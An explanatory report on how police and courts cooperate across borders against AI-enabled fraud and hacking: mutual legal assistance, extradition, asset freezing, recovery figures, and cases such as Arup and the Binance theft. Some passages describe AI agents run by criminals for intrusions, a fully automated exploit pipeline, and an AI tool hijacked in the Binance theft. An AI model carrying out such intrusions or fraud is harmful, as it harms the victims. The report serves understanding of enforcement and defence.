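# Cross-border law enforcement against AI-enabled crime: how it works and how fast it can go

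## What has to cross a border in a case of AI-enabled crime?

Cross-border law enforcement is the work that police, prosecutors and courts do when a crime involves more than one country, for example when the victim is in one, the money in another and the offender in a third. States developed its methods for smuggling, drug trafficking and bank fraud, and now apply them to AI-enabled crime, meaning crime committed partly with AI, such as by using it to imitate a voice, write to victims or find a way into a computer system. In *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, a review from the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, Lucente (2026) identified evidence and cross-border cooperation as the main limit on the response to organised crime, because neither keeps up with how fast criminal markets adapt.

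### Old offences with new tools

Most known AI-enabled crime is fraud, extortion, computer intrusion or another existing offence. Maras (2026), in *AI crime*, sorts the cases into four groups, three of them borrowed from the criminologist David Wall. In crimes against the machine, offenders use AI to write malware or find weaknesses in a network. In crimes using the machine, they use AI for fraud, sexual extortion or harassment. For example, a grandparent gets a call from what sounds like a grandchild in jail, asking for money. Crimes in the machine concern content, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In crimes by the machine, an autonomous system would itself commit the offence. Only this last group raises a new legal problem, which is who is liable, and Maras treats such crimes as a future prospect.

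Fraud law shows why it matters little which tool a criminal uses. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a global treaty on cybercrime (text in Council of the European Union, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, 2025). Article 13 requires states to make it a crime to use a computer or communications system, with dishonest intent, to deceive someone into doing something they would not otherwise do and so cause them a loss of property. This covers a phone scam that uses a cloned voice as well as one by a human impostor. Rose Bernard, who coordinates cybercrime operations at the international police organisation INTERPOL, says in its *Spotlight Cybercrime Innovation* that the crimes are not changing and that in five years criminals will be using some other tool. The Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* finds that the core problem with online scams is weak implementation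 and enforcement, not a general shortage of laws.

The claim that old offences cover most AI-enabled crime rests on the kinds of case that have come to light, because nobody has counted the cases. Maras points out that countries share no definition of AI crime and no method of recording it, so researchers rely on court cases, press releases and news reports. Lucente likewise found no comparable evidence of how widely offenders use these tools or how much the tools help them.

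Some governments still want new offences. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) compares the proposals states have submitted for an addition to the treaty. China's would criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI, and Russia's would cover the criminal use of AI among a very long list of other conduct. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway and New Zealand urge restraint. Norway cautions against creating a new offence where the technology does not materially change the nature, scale or impact of the conduct.

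The Convention is not yet in force. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and as of 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed it but only three had ratified it. The United States had not signed (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Police and prosecutors therefore still work under older treaties, many of them between two countries. The Convention is still a useful guide to how cooperation works, because much of its chapter on the subject repeats the wording of earlier UN treaties on organised crime and corruption.

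### Why police powers stop at the border

A country's criminal law can cover acts committed in places where its police may not operate without permission. In *The Case of the SS "Lotus"* (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that international law does not generally stop a state from trying a case in its own courts over acts committed abroad. The court also held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. Brownlie's *Principles of Public International Law*, a standard textbook, says in a passage reproduced by the legal database i-law that officials may not arrest people, serve a summons or carry out a police or tax investigation in another state without its consent. Article 5 of the UN Convention preserves this rule.

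The rule applies to documents and data as well as to people. The UK's Serious Fraud Office can compel disclosure of documents, and it tried to use that power to obtain material that a foreign company, KBR, Inc., held overseas. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the office's powers "are not global", in the words of UKSCBlog's *Case Comment* (2021). If a foreign company neither is registered in the UK nor does business there, the law firm Sidley (2021) explained, the office now has to rely on mutual legal assistance or, where one is available, an overseas production order. This is a binding order for a company in another country to hand over specified data.

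Each official channel for cross-border work is, in effect, a way to get the other state's consent, either case by case or in advance by treaty.

### An invented case

The following case is invented, but each part of it is fairly common. A payments clerk at an engineering firm in country A gets a call from someone using a cloned voice that sounds exactly like the firm's finance director, who wants a supplier paid at once. The clerk sends the money to an account in country B held by a money mule, a person or company that receives stolen money and passes it on. The mule sends it to a cryptocurrency exchange in country C. The offender cloned the voice using a service from an AI company in country D, and lives in country E.

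Police in A can open a fraud investigation without asking anybody, since the firm lost its money there. Almost everything else they need is abroad: the money, the evidence and the suspect.

To stop the money, A's authorities want to reach someone in B or C with the power to freeze it, which means temporarily blocking it in an account or wallet. Requests usually go from police to police or between financial intelligence units (FIUs), the national bodies that receive reports of suspicious transactions and share them with police and with FIUs abroad.

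Evidence crosses the border through mutual legal assistance (MLA), a formal request by one state for another to gather evidence or seize property for a criminal case. The prosecutor in A drafts the request and gives it to A's central authority, the office that sends and receives such requests, usually in a justice ministry. That office sends it to its counterpart in B, which either executes it or passes it to a prosecutor or court that can. Article 40 of the Convention requires the request to set out the facts, the investigation it belongs to, the help A wants and its purpose, and the people and accounts concerned where A can identify them.

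Bringing the suspect from E to A requires extradition, the formal surrender of a suspect or convicted person by one state to another. A may first ask E to take him into custody while A prepares the full request, and can send that first request through INTERPOL.

Set out by country, the case looks like this:

| Country | What A needs from it | How A tries to secure it | How A obtains it formally |
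|---|---|---|---|
| B, the mule's bank | Any money still there; records of the account | FIU or police contact, leading to a freeze | MLA for the records and for confiscation |
| C, the crypto exchange | The funds; the identity behind the wallet | FIU or police contact, leading to a freeze | MLA for the records and for confiscation |
| D, the AI company | Records of who made the voice | Preservation request | MLA, or a production order sent straight to the company where the law allows it |
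| E, the suspect's home | The suspect; his phone and computer | Police contact, leading to provisional arrest | Extradition for the suspect, MLA for the devices |

A preservation request asks a company to keep specified data until a legal order for them arrives. The data in D are of three kinds, which the law usually treats differently. Subscriber data show who holds an account, traffic data show when and from where someone used it, and content data show what the user said or made with it. In this case the content data might include the script of the call and the audio file, which would tie the account to the fraud. The subscriber and traffic data might tie the account to the man in E.

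A cannot send all its requests at the outset, which the table does not show. On the day the clerk reports the loss, the police know of one account in B. They learn about the exchange in C only when somebody in B tells them where the money went. They may not know that D is involved until they work out which service produced the voice, and they have no name to send to E until they find one in records from C or D. A delay at any step holds up the steps after it.

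### Intelligence and evidence

The early stages of this chain depend mostly on intelligence, meaning information that helps investigators decide what to do next. Evidence is material that a court will accept as proof. The same fact can be intelligence or evidence, depending on how investigators received it.

If an officer in B tells a colleague in A, over a secure line, that the mule's account belongs to a shell company and that the money left for the exchange in C, A can turn to C. The officer's word will usually not be enough to prove in A's courts who controlled the account. The prosecutor needs the bank's own records, as originals or certified copies, and must be able to show where they came from and that they were obtained lawfully. The defence can challenge any of this, and the formalities of MLA exist so that the evidence can withstand those challenges. Under article 40 of the Convention,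 A makes its request in a form that lets B confirm it is authentic. B carries it out under its own law but follows the procedures A has specified where possible, because A's judges will apply A's rules to the records.

Intelligence can move faster because it leaves most of this out. Article 40 allows authorities to pass on information without being asked if they think it would help an inquiry abroad, and article 51 encourages the same for information about the proceeds of crime. The sender may require the receiver to keep the information confidential or restrict its use, and FIUs commonly share on the condition that the information does not go into a court file without their agreement. Evidence is also subject to limits. A may not use evidence from B in a different investigation unless B consents first, although A may always disclose material that helps an accused person.

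Police use the informal channels heavily. INTERPOL reported in 2026 that the number of fraud-related notices and diffusions, the two kinds of alert that circulate among police through its network, had risen by 54 per cent since 2024. It also said it had supported its members in more than 1,500 transnational fraud cases over the same period. These figures measure how much police communicate about fraud, but not how often this led to a usable record or an arrest.

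Countries draw the line between intelligence and evidence in different places. Some courts admit material that police exchanged informally, particularly if nobody had to use compulsory powers to get it. An investigator in A has to know A's rules of evidence before deciding which requests can stay informal.

### When both countries must call it a crime

Even a well-drafted request can fail on dual criminality, the condition that the conduct be a crime in both the requesting and the requested state. The rationale is that a state should not use its police and courts to punish something it permits at home. Under article 35 of the UN Convention, the conduct must be a crime in both countries, but they can name the offence differently or put it in different categories. If A had a special offence of "deepfake fraud" and E had only ordinary fraud, A's request would still meet the condition, because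 deceiving a clerk out of the firm's money is a crime in both.

How strictly the condition applies depends on what A is asking for. Under the Convention, extradition normally requires it, though a state may waive it if its own law allows. A state may refuse MLA if the condition is not met, but it may also choose to help. Requests to preserve data generally don't have to meet it, which makes sense because keeping a file from deletion is not very intrusive and gives lawyers time to argue the remaining issues.

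Voice-clone fraud is therefore an easy case. Cooperation is harder where national laws differ. Article 14 allows a state to limit its offence of child sexual abuse material to images of an existing person, so a wholly synthetic image could be a serious crime in one country and fall outside the equivalent offence in another. Many legal systems have no counterpart to an offence of spreading false information with AI, like the one China proposes, and requests based on it would often fail. Any AI-specific crime that only one country has enacted would present the same difficulty. This is a practical reason to charge AI-enabled crime under traditional offences wherever they fit.

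Surrender brings a further limit, the rule of speciality, under which the receiving state may try a person only for the offences for which they were surrendered. Suppose E extradites the suspect for the fraud on the engineering firm, and A's police then find the names of forty other victims on his laptop. A's prosecutors would normally need E's consent to add charges for those victims. The rule stops a state from obtaining someone on one charge and then trying them on another for which the other state would not have surrendered them. The Convention has no speciality clause and leaves the conditions of extradition to domestic law and other treaties, where the rule is a standard term.

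The person at the keyboard in E may also be a victim. The Stimson Center cites a UN estimate that traffickers have brought at least 300,000 people into scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where their captors force them to commit fraud. Under the widely accepted non-punishment principle, states should not prosecute trafficked people for crimes they committed as a direct consequence of being trafficked. However, the Stimson Center found that authorities often treat these workers as suspects first. A may then work to extradite someone it should not prosecute, while the organisers stay out of reach.

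### Freezing is not recovery

A freeze keeps the money where it is but does not return it to the firm in A. Returning frozen money to the victim, called recovery, usually takes further legal steps in the country where the money is held, unless a bank or court there can send it straight back.

Under the Convention, B may lift the freeze if A does not follow up with sufficient and timely evidence, so a freeze that began with a quick call between FIUs soon depends on the slower formal channel. The next step is confiscation, which is permanent and requires an order from a court or other competent authority. B can enforce an order from A's courts or have its own authorities issue one. People who acquired some of the money in good faith keep their rights to it. The last step is return, where B's duty is weak. Under article 52, if A asks, B gives "priority consideration" to returning the property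 so that A can compensate the victims, to the extent that B's law permits. The amount that police report as frozen is therefore the most that victims can hope to get back from that freeze, and they may well get less.

The wallet in C poses a further problem because older confiscation laws were not written with crypto-assets in mind. In 2026 the European Union and eight countries, including the United Kingdom, signed a new protocol that, according to the Council of Europe (2026), strengthens authorities' power to confiscate criminal assets, including crypto-assets. The protocol will help the firm in A only if countries like C join it.

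## How fast do AI-enabled fraud and hacking move?

The speed of AI-enabled crime varies greatly with the type of offence. Hackers who get into a company's network can start copying its data within minutes. A fraud that needs only one call and one payment, like the one against the firm in country A, can be over in an afternoon. Investment and romance frauds usually run for weeks or months, and victims report losing far more money to them than to fake payment instructions.

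All of these crimes go through preparation, contact with the victim, the payment or break-in, dispersal of the money or data, and discovery. Police abroad can rarely act before discovery, because nobody has told them about the crime. The time between the payment or theft and the victim noticing it therefore matters most to them.

### From break-in to theft

Most published timings for hacking come from security companies. They see many intrusions, but mainly against their own clients, and they sell products for stopping fast attacks. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time criminals take to get from the first computer they enter to others on the same network. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) adds cases up to June 2026. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives figures from investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm.

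| What the company timed | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First access to spread within the network, average for criminal groups in 2025 | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| The same, fastest case | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| First access to the start of data theft, one case | Within 4 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Takeover of an employee's account to data theft, one criminal group | Under 5 minutes | CrowdStrike |
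| First access to hand-off to a second criminal group, median for 2025 | 22 seconds | Kutscher |
| Break-in to discovery, median for 2025 | 14 days | Kutscher |

It is hard to tell how much of this speed comes from AI. CrowdStrike credits AI with making the average breakout 65 per cent faster than in 2024, but that average covers criminal intrusions in general, including those that didn't use AI. The group that stole data in under five minutes belongs to a wave of attackers who phone employees and pose as IT staff, which a persuasive caller can do without a synthetic voice.

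The 22-second figure has even less to do with AI. Some gangs specialise in breaking in, then pass their access to another gang, such as one that deploys ransomware. In 2022 the hand-off took more than eight hours. It now takes seconds because the first gang often installs the second gang's malware during the break-in. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, this division of labour appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from human and organisational failures.

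For cross-border enforcement, the 14 days it takes to discover an intrusion matter more than how quickly hackers steal the data. Whether they need 29 minutes or eight hours, the data are stolen long before anyone asks another country for help. Discovery can also take much longer than two weeks. Mandiant's median for espionage was 122 days, and one piece of malware stayed hidden in some networks for nearly 400. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intrusion, they have already deleted the record of how it began.

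### Intrusions run by AI agents

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude for an espionage campaign, and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Investigators documented more such intrusions in 2026. In the second quarter of that year, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run a group of AI agents that looked for vulnerable computers and collected passwords. According to CyberInsider, the attacker combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and some instruction files, and the agents handled errors themselves. The attacker built and launched the operation in less than six hours. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro that criminals will gravitate to attacks "that are faster than we can respond to".

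In November 2026 Google reported what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. The system monitors widely used software for security updates, compares the code before and after each one to infer which flaw the developers fixed, then writes and launches an attack on that flaw (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

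People still had to set the system up. Its configuration file included instructions on where to enter API keys, the credentials that give a program access to an online service. Investigators therefore still have suspects to find, and possibly accounts to trace. The tools also leave plenty of forensic evidence because they operate quickly rather than stealthily.

Several governments reported AI-assisted attacks in the last week of November. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed its first five cases of attacks using AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, though without major disruption. Italy's national response team had seen agents break into many systems within a few hours, changing their approach within seconds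 when something failed. India's agency warned that attackers there were abusing trusted business processes to trigger payments, which removes the need to deceive a clerk, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

These reports are early and the numbers are small. The Swiss count includes smaller companies that came forward voluntarily, so it gives little idea of how many others there were. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But the agency believes the attackers are exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools offer nothing a typical attacker could not already get. It says AI adds speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost.

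Defenders now have little time to fix a known flaw. CrowdStrike found that, for flaws with published demonstration code, 88 per cent of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of publication. But exploits produced by automation can be faulty. After developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a common web programming language, on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Google found that most did not work.

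### What AI speeds up in a fraud, and what payments speed up

AI mainly saves fraudsters work in preparing scams and contacting victims. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes chat generators that quickly write official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name, and cloned voices used to request payments. In investment fraud, AI lets offenders produce thousands of conversations that each look different. The same number of fraudsters can therefore work on many more victims at once, though any one victim won't necessarily pay sooner.

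INTERPOL found in its 2026 fraud threat assessment that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. It also warned that AI agents can plan and run a whole fraud campaign, from researching victims to demanding a ransom. The profit figure doesn't measure speed, and part of the difference could arise because the most successful gangs can afford the best tools. Scam centres also still rely on large numbers of trafficked workers, so automation has not yet replaced human labour.

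AI affects the pace much less once the victim has paid. Instant bank payments arrive within seconds and cryptocurrency transfers usually within minutes, whether or not they are fraudulent. Banks also cannot reverse cryptocurrency transfers. Cryptocurrency was involved in $11.4 billion of the losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025, more than half of the total.

Offenders can also make money hard to follow by splitting it up. The FBI says that offenders who take over a victim's bank account may send 50 or more transfers at once to accounts at several banks. The transfers go through ACH, an American system that processes payments in batches rather than instantly, but investigators still have to contact every bank involved.

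Two FBI cases from 2025 show how much the dispersal of stolen money varies. In March, a home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a money mule's account after getting an email that seemed to come from the title company. The mule, also a scam victim, had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In August, other home buyers sent $449,000 to a fraudulent account, and the full amount was still there when the FBI contacted the bank.

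### The Arup case

The best-known deepfake payment fraud happened in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company. A finance employee received a message, apparently from the company's UK-based chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing at first, but then joined a video call and saw the finance officer and several colleagues. Hong Kong police later said everyone else on the call was fake. They believed the offenders had downloaded videos of the real people and used AI to add the voices.

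The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts in Hong Kong. The employee discovered the fraud about a week after the first message, after checking with head office. Police had arrested nobody when they made the case public in February 2024. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim, but did not announce recovering any of the money.

The deception depended on AI, but once the call ended, the offenders needed only ordinary bank transfers and a victim who did not check for several days. All five accounts were in Hong Kong, so if the employee had phoned head office after the first transfer, police there might have been able to deal with the money without another country's help.

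### Frauds that take months

Some people in the industry think nearly all fraud is becoming this fast or faster. *Financial Crime is Scaling Faster than Institutions Meant to Stop It* (Maclean, 2026) reports a warning by Brian Hanley of the Global Anti-Scam Alliance that the time from first contact to irreversible loss is shrinking from days or weeks to hours. This was an opinion, not a measurement, and Hanley gave it at a conference hosted by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells fraud-prevention services. He also said there that investment scams make up 60 per cent of losses in Southeast Asia, and that the offenders now keep up longer and more credible contact with their victims. If so, the most costly frauds in that region are not getting faster.

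Cryptocurrency investment frauds, which the FBI calls "long-term scams", draw victims in gradually. The offenders make contact through a text message, a dating app or an advertisement, move the conversation to a messaging service, and often introduce the victim to a group of supposed experts. The victim makes a deposit on a fake trading platform, sees fake profits and invests more, sometimes with a loan the offenders offer. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the offenders demand taxes and fees, and then disappear. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion this way in 2025, about a third of all losses reported to IC3.

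Because the victim pays many times, police have a chance to step in before the fraud is complete. The FBI and the US Secret Service started Operation Level Up in January 2024 to find people in the middle of such a fraud and warn them. In 2025 it notified 3,780 victims, and 78 per cent of them did not know they were being defrauded. One was about to cash out $750,000 of retirement savings, and another was going to sell her house to invest $500,000.

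The operation looks for people who are still paying, so the 78 per cent does not describe investment-fraud victims in general. The FBI estimates that its warnings saved victims $226 million in 2025, or about $60,000 each, but this depends on a guess about how much more they would have paid. Even if the estimate is right, the saving is about 3 per cent of what Americans reported losing to these frauds that year. Still, the operation shows that a phone call can stop a victim from sending money that police would otherwise have to chase across several countries. The call does not help recover money the victim sent months earlier, which may have passed through many accounts by then.

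### What the FBI counted

The FBI's 2025 report was the first to give a figure for AI-related losses, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2 per cent of the just over one million complaints it received and 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

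Investment fraud, which is slow, accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses. Business email compromise, in which offenders send a company false payment instructions, accounted for $30 million, and "distress" scams, which may use the cloned voice of a relative in trouble, for just over $5 million. Arup lost almost as much in one week as the combined 2025 losses of all American businesses that reported an AI-related email compromise.

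The true figures are probably a good deal higher, because IC3 depends on victims to report the crime and to notice that AI was involved, which is harder when the imitation is good. Someone who thinks they spent three months chatting with a financial adviser has no way of knowing whether a person or a program wrote the messages. The FBI compares total investment-fraud losses of $8.6 billion with the $632 million reported as involving AI, and takes the gap as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The gap alone doesn't prove this, since investment fraud long predates chatbots and some offenders still don't use them. Some complaints may also mention AI when it didn't cause the loss, but this is probably a smaller problem, as victims have little reason to mention AI unless they saw some sign of it.

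## Can stolen money be stopped abroad in time?

Authorities can often stop stolen money abroad if the victim reports the transfer within two or three days and the money is still in a bank account. If the thief took cryptocurrency, the company that issues it can sometimes block it in under an hour. But neither method reaches most of the money victims report losing, and victims get back only part of what banks and companies freeze.

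### How a recall works

In the invented case, suppose the engineering firm in A finds out the next morning that its finance director never asked for the payment. An attempt to get the money back from the mule's bank in B then runs roughly like this:

1. The firm reports the fraud to its own bank and to the police.
2. The bank sends a recall message to the mule's bank. It often adds an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other bank's loss if the recall turns out to be unjustified.
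3. The police check the complaint and pass the details of the transfer to A's FIU, or to police in B.
4. A's FIU sends the details to B's FIU and asks it to stop the money.
5. B's FIU or police contact the mule's bank, which looks at what is left in the account and where the rest went.
6. The bank, or an authority with the power to order it, freezes the balance.
7. The bank sends the money back, or a court in B decides who owns it.

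The recall request from the victim's bank is the quickest step, but the mule's bank doesn't have to comply. It usually can't take money out of the mule's account without the mule's consent or a legal order. A call from the authorities makes a difference even before there is an order. In the August 2025 case of the $449,000 house payment, the buyers' attorneys had made no progress with the receiving bank before the FBI contacted it.

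A request can cross the border by several routes. The Egmont Group, an association of 182 financial intelligence units (FIUs), runs a secure network that its members use to exchange information. INTERPOL's Global Rapid Intervention of Payments (I-GRIP), which began in 2022, carries stop-payment requests between police forces. I-GRIP is useful where the police, rather than the FIU, have the power to act.

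The United States has two linked schemes. In the FBI's Financial Fraud Kill Chain, a team at the Internet Crime Complaint Center contacts American banks directly about transfers within the country. For transfers abroad, the team works with FBI staff at embassies, foreign police and the Rapid Response Program of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the American FIU. FinCEN (2026) tells victims not to contact it, because it acts only when a law enforcement agency refers a case. The police need the names and numbers of both accounts, the banks and the countries of their branches, the date, the currency and the amount. A firm tricked into one payment can supply all this in minutes, but doing so is harder for someone who made forty payments to a fake trading platform.

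If the FBI team learns when it starts the process that the mule has already passed the money on (a "second hop"), it also asks for freezes at the next bank. Each further transfer involves another bank and possibly another country.

### Who has the power to freeze

A's authorities can't block an account in B, for the reasons that stop their police from making arrests there. FinCEN describes its own role as encouraging foreign authorities to stop and return the money under their own laws. Those laws differ in who can act and for how long:

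| Place | Who can block the money | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The bank, under its contract with the customer, or a court | Until the bank releases it or the court rules |
| United Kingdom | The National Crime Agency, by refusing consent to a transaction that a bank has reported | 31 days, which a court can extend by up to 186 |
| European Union, under rules due by July 2027 | The FIU | 10 working days for a transaction, 5 for an account |
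| Hong Kong | The police, by telling the bank that they do not consent to it dealing with the money | Normally up to six months, with monthly reviews |

A freeze of five or ten working days is long enough to find out whether the money is stolen, but rarely long enough for a formal request from another country to arrive. Authorities in the country where the money is held therefore usually need a domestic court order to keep it in place while the other country prepares its request.

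The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, revised its asset recovery rules in November 2023 to try to close the gaps between these laws. Recommendation 4 now requires every country to enable its FIU or another authority to take immediate action to suspend a suspicious transaction or withhold consent to it. The suspension must last long enough for officials to analyse the transaction and start a formal freeze. Recommendation 38 requires countries to act quickly on foreign requests to trace, freeze and confiscate criminal property.

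FATF's standards are not a treaty, but it enforces them through inspections by other countries and by publishing lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Being listed can make banks elsewhere reluctant to deal with a country. FATF asks for speed but doesn't set a number of hours, so a country can have the right law and still not answer a Friday night request until Monday.

A further revision, in June 2025, is meant to stop some fraudulent or mistaken cross-border payments before they are sent. By the end of 2030, banks should have tools to protect customers making these payments, such as checking that the recipient's name matches the account. A name check would help against a mule using an unrelated name, but not against one who has registered a company with a name like the supplier's.

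### What the kill chain freezes

In 2025 the FBI started the kill chain in 3,900 incidents, in which offenders had tried to steal $1.164 billion. Banks froze $679 million of this, or 58 per cent. Transfers abroad accounted for 326 of the incidents and $172 million of the frozen money. The FBI doesn't give how much offenders tried to move abroad, so readers can't calculate a separate success rate for those cases.

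The rate has fallen for several years while the sums have grown. The FBI's earlier annual reports put it at 74 per cent of $443 million in 2021, 71 per cent of $758 million in 2023 and 66 per cent of $848 million in 2024. The rate may have fallen because the mix of cases changed, even if banks and police are no slower. The 2021 figure covered only business email compromise between American accounts, whereas the FBI now also uses the process for transfers abroad and for account takeovers, which scatter the money across many accounts. Offenders may also be emptying accounts faster. The published figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

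The money banks froze in 2025 equals about 3 per cent of all losses reported to the FBI that year. The difference between 58 per cent and 3 per cent comes mainly from which cases enter the process. The FBI used the process for about one complaint in 260. The average attempted theft in those cases was almost $300,000, compared with an average loss of about $20,700 across all complaints. They are mostly large bank transfers that somebody noticed early and for which the victim could name the receiving account. The 58 per cent does not include a person who sent cryptocurrency to a romance fraudster in the spring and reported it in the autumn.

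Even if banks had frozen every dollar in those 3,900 incidents, the total would have been less than 6 per cent of reported losses. Getting more cases to the FBI in time would therefore help more victims than speeding up cooperation on the cases that already reach it in time.

A freeze can also protect later victims. After the Missouri home buyer's loss, the FBI asked a bank to freeze an account. A month later, in April 2025, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The FBI team found the account in its records and alerted the receiving bank, which checked the payment with the sending bank. The sending bank then recalled the wire.

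### What victims get back

According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to the Rapid Response Program in the year to September 2025. Foreign partners froze $182.2 million, about half of the total. By the end of the year they had returned $95.5 million of the frozen money, or about 26% of the amount reported.

The figures over longer periods are similar. Between 2015 and April 2026, the program stopped $1.8 billion and recovered just over $1 billion, on behalf of 5,790 victims. In July, FinCEN's director put the amount stopped at nearly $2 billion (Gacki, 2026, *Opening Statement of Andrea Gacki*). Victims may still receive some of the remaining money once a court case, or a dispute between several victims of the same mule, is resolved. The totals don't show how much they will never get back.

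The FBI sends its international cases through FinCEN, so these sums overlap with the FBI's and should not be added to them. FinCEN's cases are even larger than the FBI's. The program received only 392 referrals in the year, worth about $925,000 each on average.

FinCEN says it is most likely to recover stolen money when victims report a transfer within 72 hours. This is advice, not a legal deadline. The chances get worse with time, but a weekend, a bank's own checks or a slow money mule can leave the money in place for days. FinCEN's guidance gives no recovery rates for different delays, so it is unclear whether a victim who reports on the fourth day is much worse off than one who reports on the third.

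Seventy-two hours is a reasonable target for a company that has paid a false invoice, since the real supplier will soon ask for its money, but it is of little use to most victims of investment fraud, who find out after months. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN's partners froze $91 million from business email compromise and $40 million from investment fraud, although Americans reported losing almost three times as much to investment fraud as to business email compromise.

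### Recoveries in Timor-Leste and Hong Kong

I-GRIP's largest publicly known success involved an ordinary fake email. On 15 July 2024 a commodity trading firm in Singapore received a message that seemed to come from a supplier, asking it to send a pending payment to a new account in Timor-Leste. The sender's address differed slightly from the supplier's. The firm sent $42.3 million on 19 July. It discovered the fraud on 23 July, when the real supplier said it had not been paid, and went to the police that day.

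Singapore's police asked Timor-Leste for help through INTERPOL. On 25 July, six days after the transfer and two days after the report, they had confirmation that the bank was withholding $39 million still in the account. Police in Timor-Leste then arrested seven people and recovered over $2 million more. The firm had missed FinCEN's 72-hour window for reporting by a day, but a very large payment into a small banking system is hard to transfer onward without raising questions.

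The other case did involve AI. In March 2025 the finance director of a multinational company's Singapore office joined a video call on which fraudsters used deepfakes to pose as the company's executives. The director sent more than $499,000 to a local company's account, and most of it was then moved to Hong Kong. The director became suspicious when the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million. Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre contacted Hong Kong's Anti-Deception Coordination Centre, and the two police forces recovered all the money within days.

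The method was close to the one used against Arup a year earlier, but the outcome was very different for reasons unrelated to the quality of the deepfake. The Singapore victim raised the alarm within about a day or two, while Arup's employee took about a week. Singapore and Hong Kong also each have a police unit that deals with banks on scams every day, so the officers knew whom to call.

Police forces and INTERPOL choose which cases to publicise, and they naturally choose successes. The two recoveries therefore show that cooperative authorities can recover stolen money when a firm reports early, but not how often they do. A request to a country with no such unit may go unanswered.

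### Tracing and freezing cryptocurrency

If the money reaches the exchange in C, investigators can trace it more easily than a bank transfer, because most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. The ledger shows addresses instead of names, but analytics firms such as Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs work out which addresses belong to the same person and which belong to known exchanges. Police in A can therefore follow the money from country to country without asking anyone's permission.

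Even when investigators can trace stolen cryptocurrency, someone with control over the asset has to stop it. An exchange controls its customers' accounts and can freeze them as a bank would. FATF's standards also require it to know who its customers are, so it may be able to identify the holder of a frozen account. The issuer of a stablecoin, a token that tracks the value of a currency such as the dollar, can block any wallet that holds the token. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody can freeze them once they are in a wallet that only the thief controls.

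A stablecoin freeze works in every country at once because the token's software blocks the payment wherever the thief is. The issuer needs no help from B, C or E. A freeze is therefore much faster than a request between states, but it also skips the consent and legal checks that those requests are meant to provide.

Thieves therefore try to change stablecoins into cryptocurrency without an issuer. They can do this on decentralised exchanges, which are programs that swap one token for another without identity checks. They can also use a bridge, a service that takes a token on one blockchain and pays out on another. Investigators then have to match the deposit with the payout by time and amount. In a coinjoin, many people combine their bitcoin payments into one transaction, which makes it hard to tell whose coins went where.

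Laundering speed varies with the size of the theft. According to Coin360, the security firm CertiK found that North Korean hackers laundered 86 per cent of the funds in one major case within a month. A thief with a few hundred thousand dollars can probably launder it much faster, because a small sale doesn't move the market or attract attention.

Some of these thefts use AI. In November 2026 the FBI blamed North Korea for FaceStealer, a scheme that hijacked people's messaging apps and used deepfake videos to steal $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months, according to the Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026).

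### The Binance theft

The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026 is the best test so far of how much stolen cryptocurrency anyone can stop. The attackers first deceived an engineer with a fake job offer, and Binance's investigation found that they also hijacked an AI tool. They took about $6.36 billion on ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group, though North Korea denies it.

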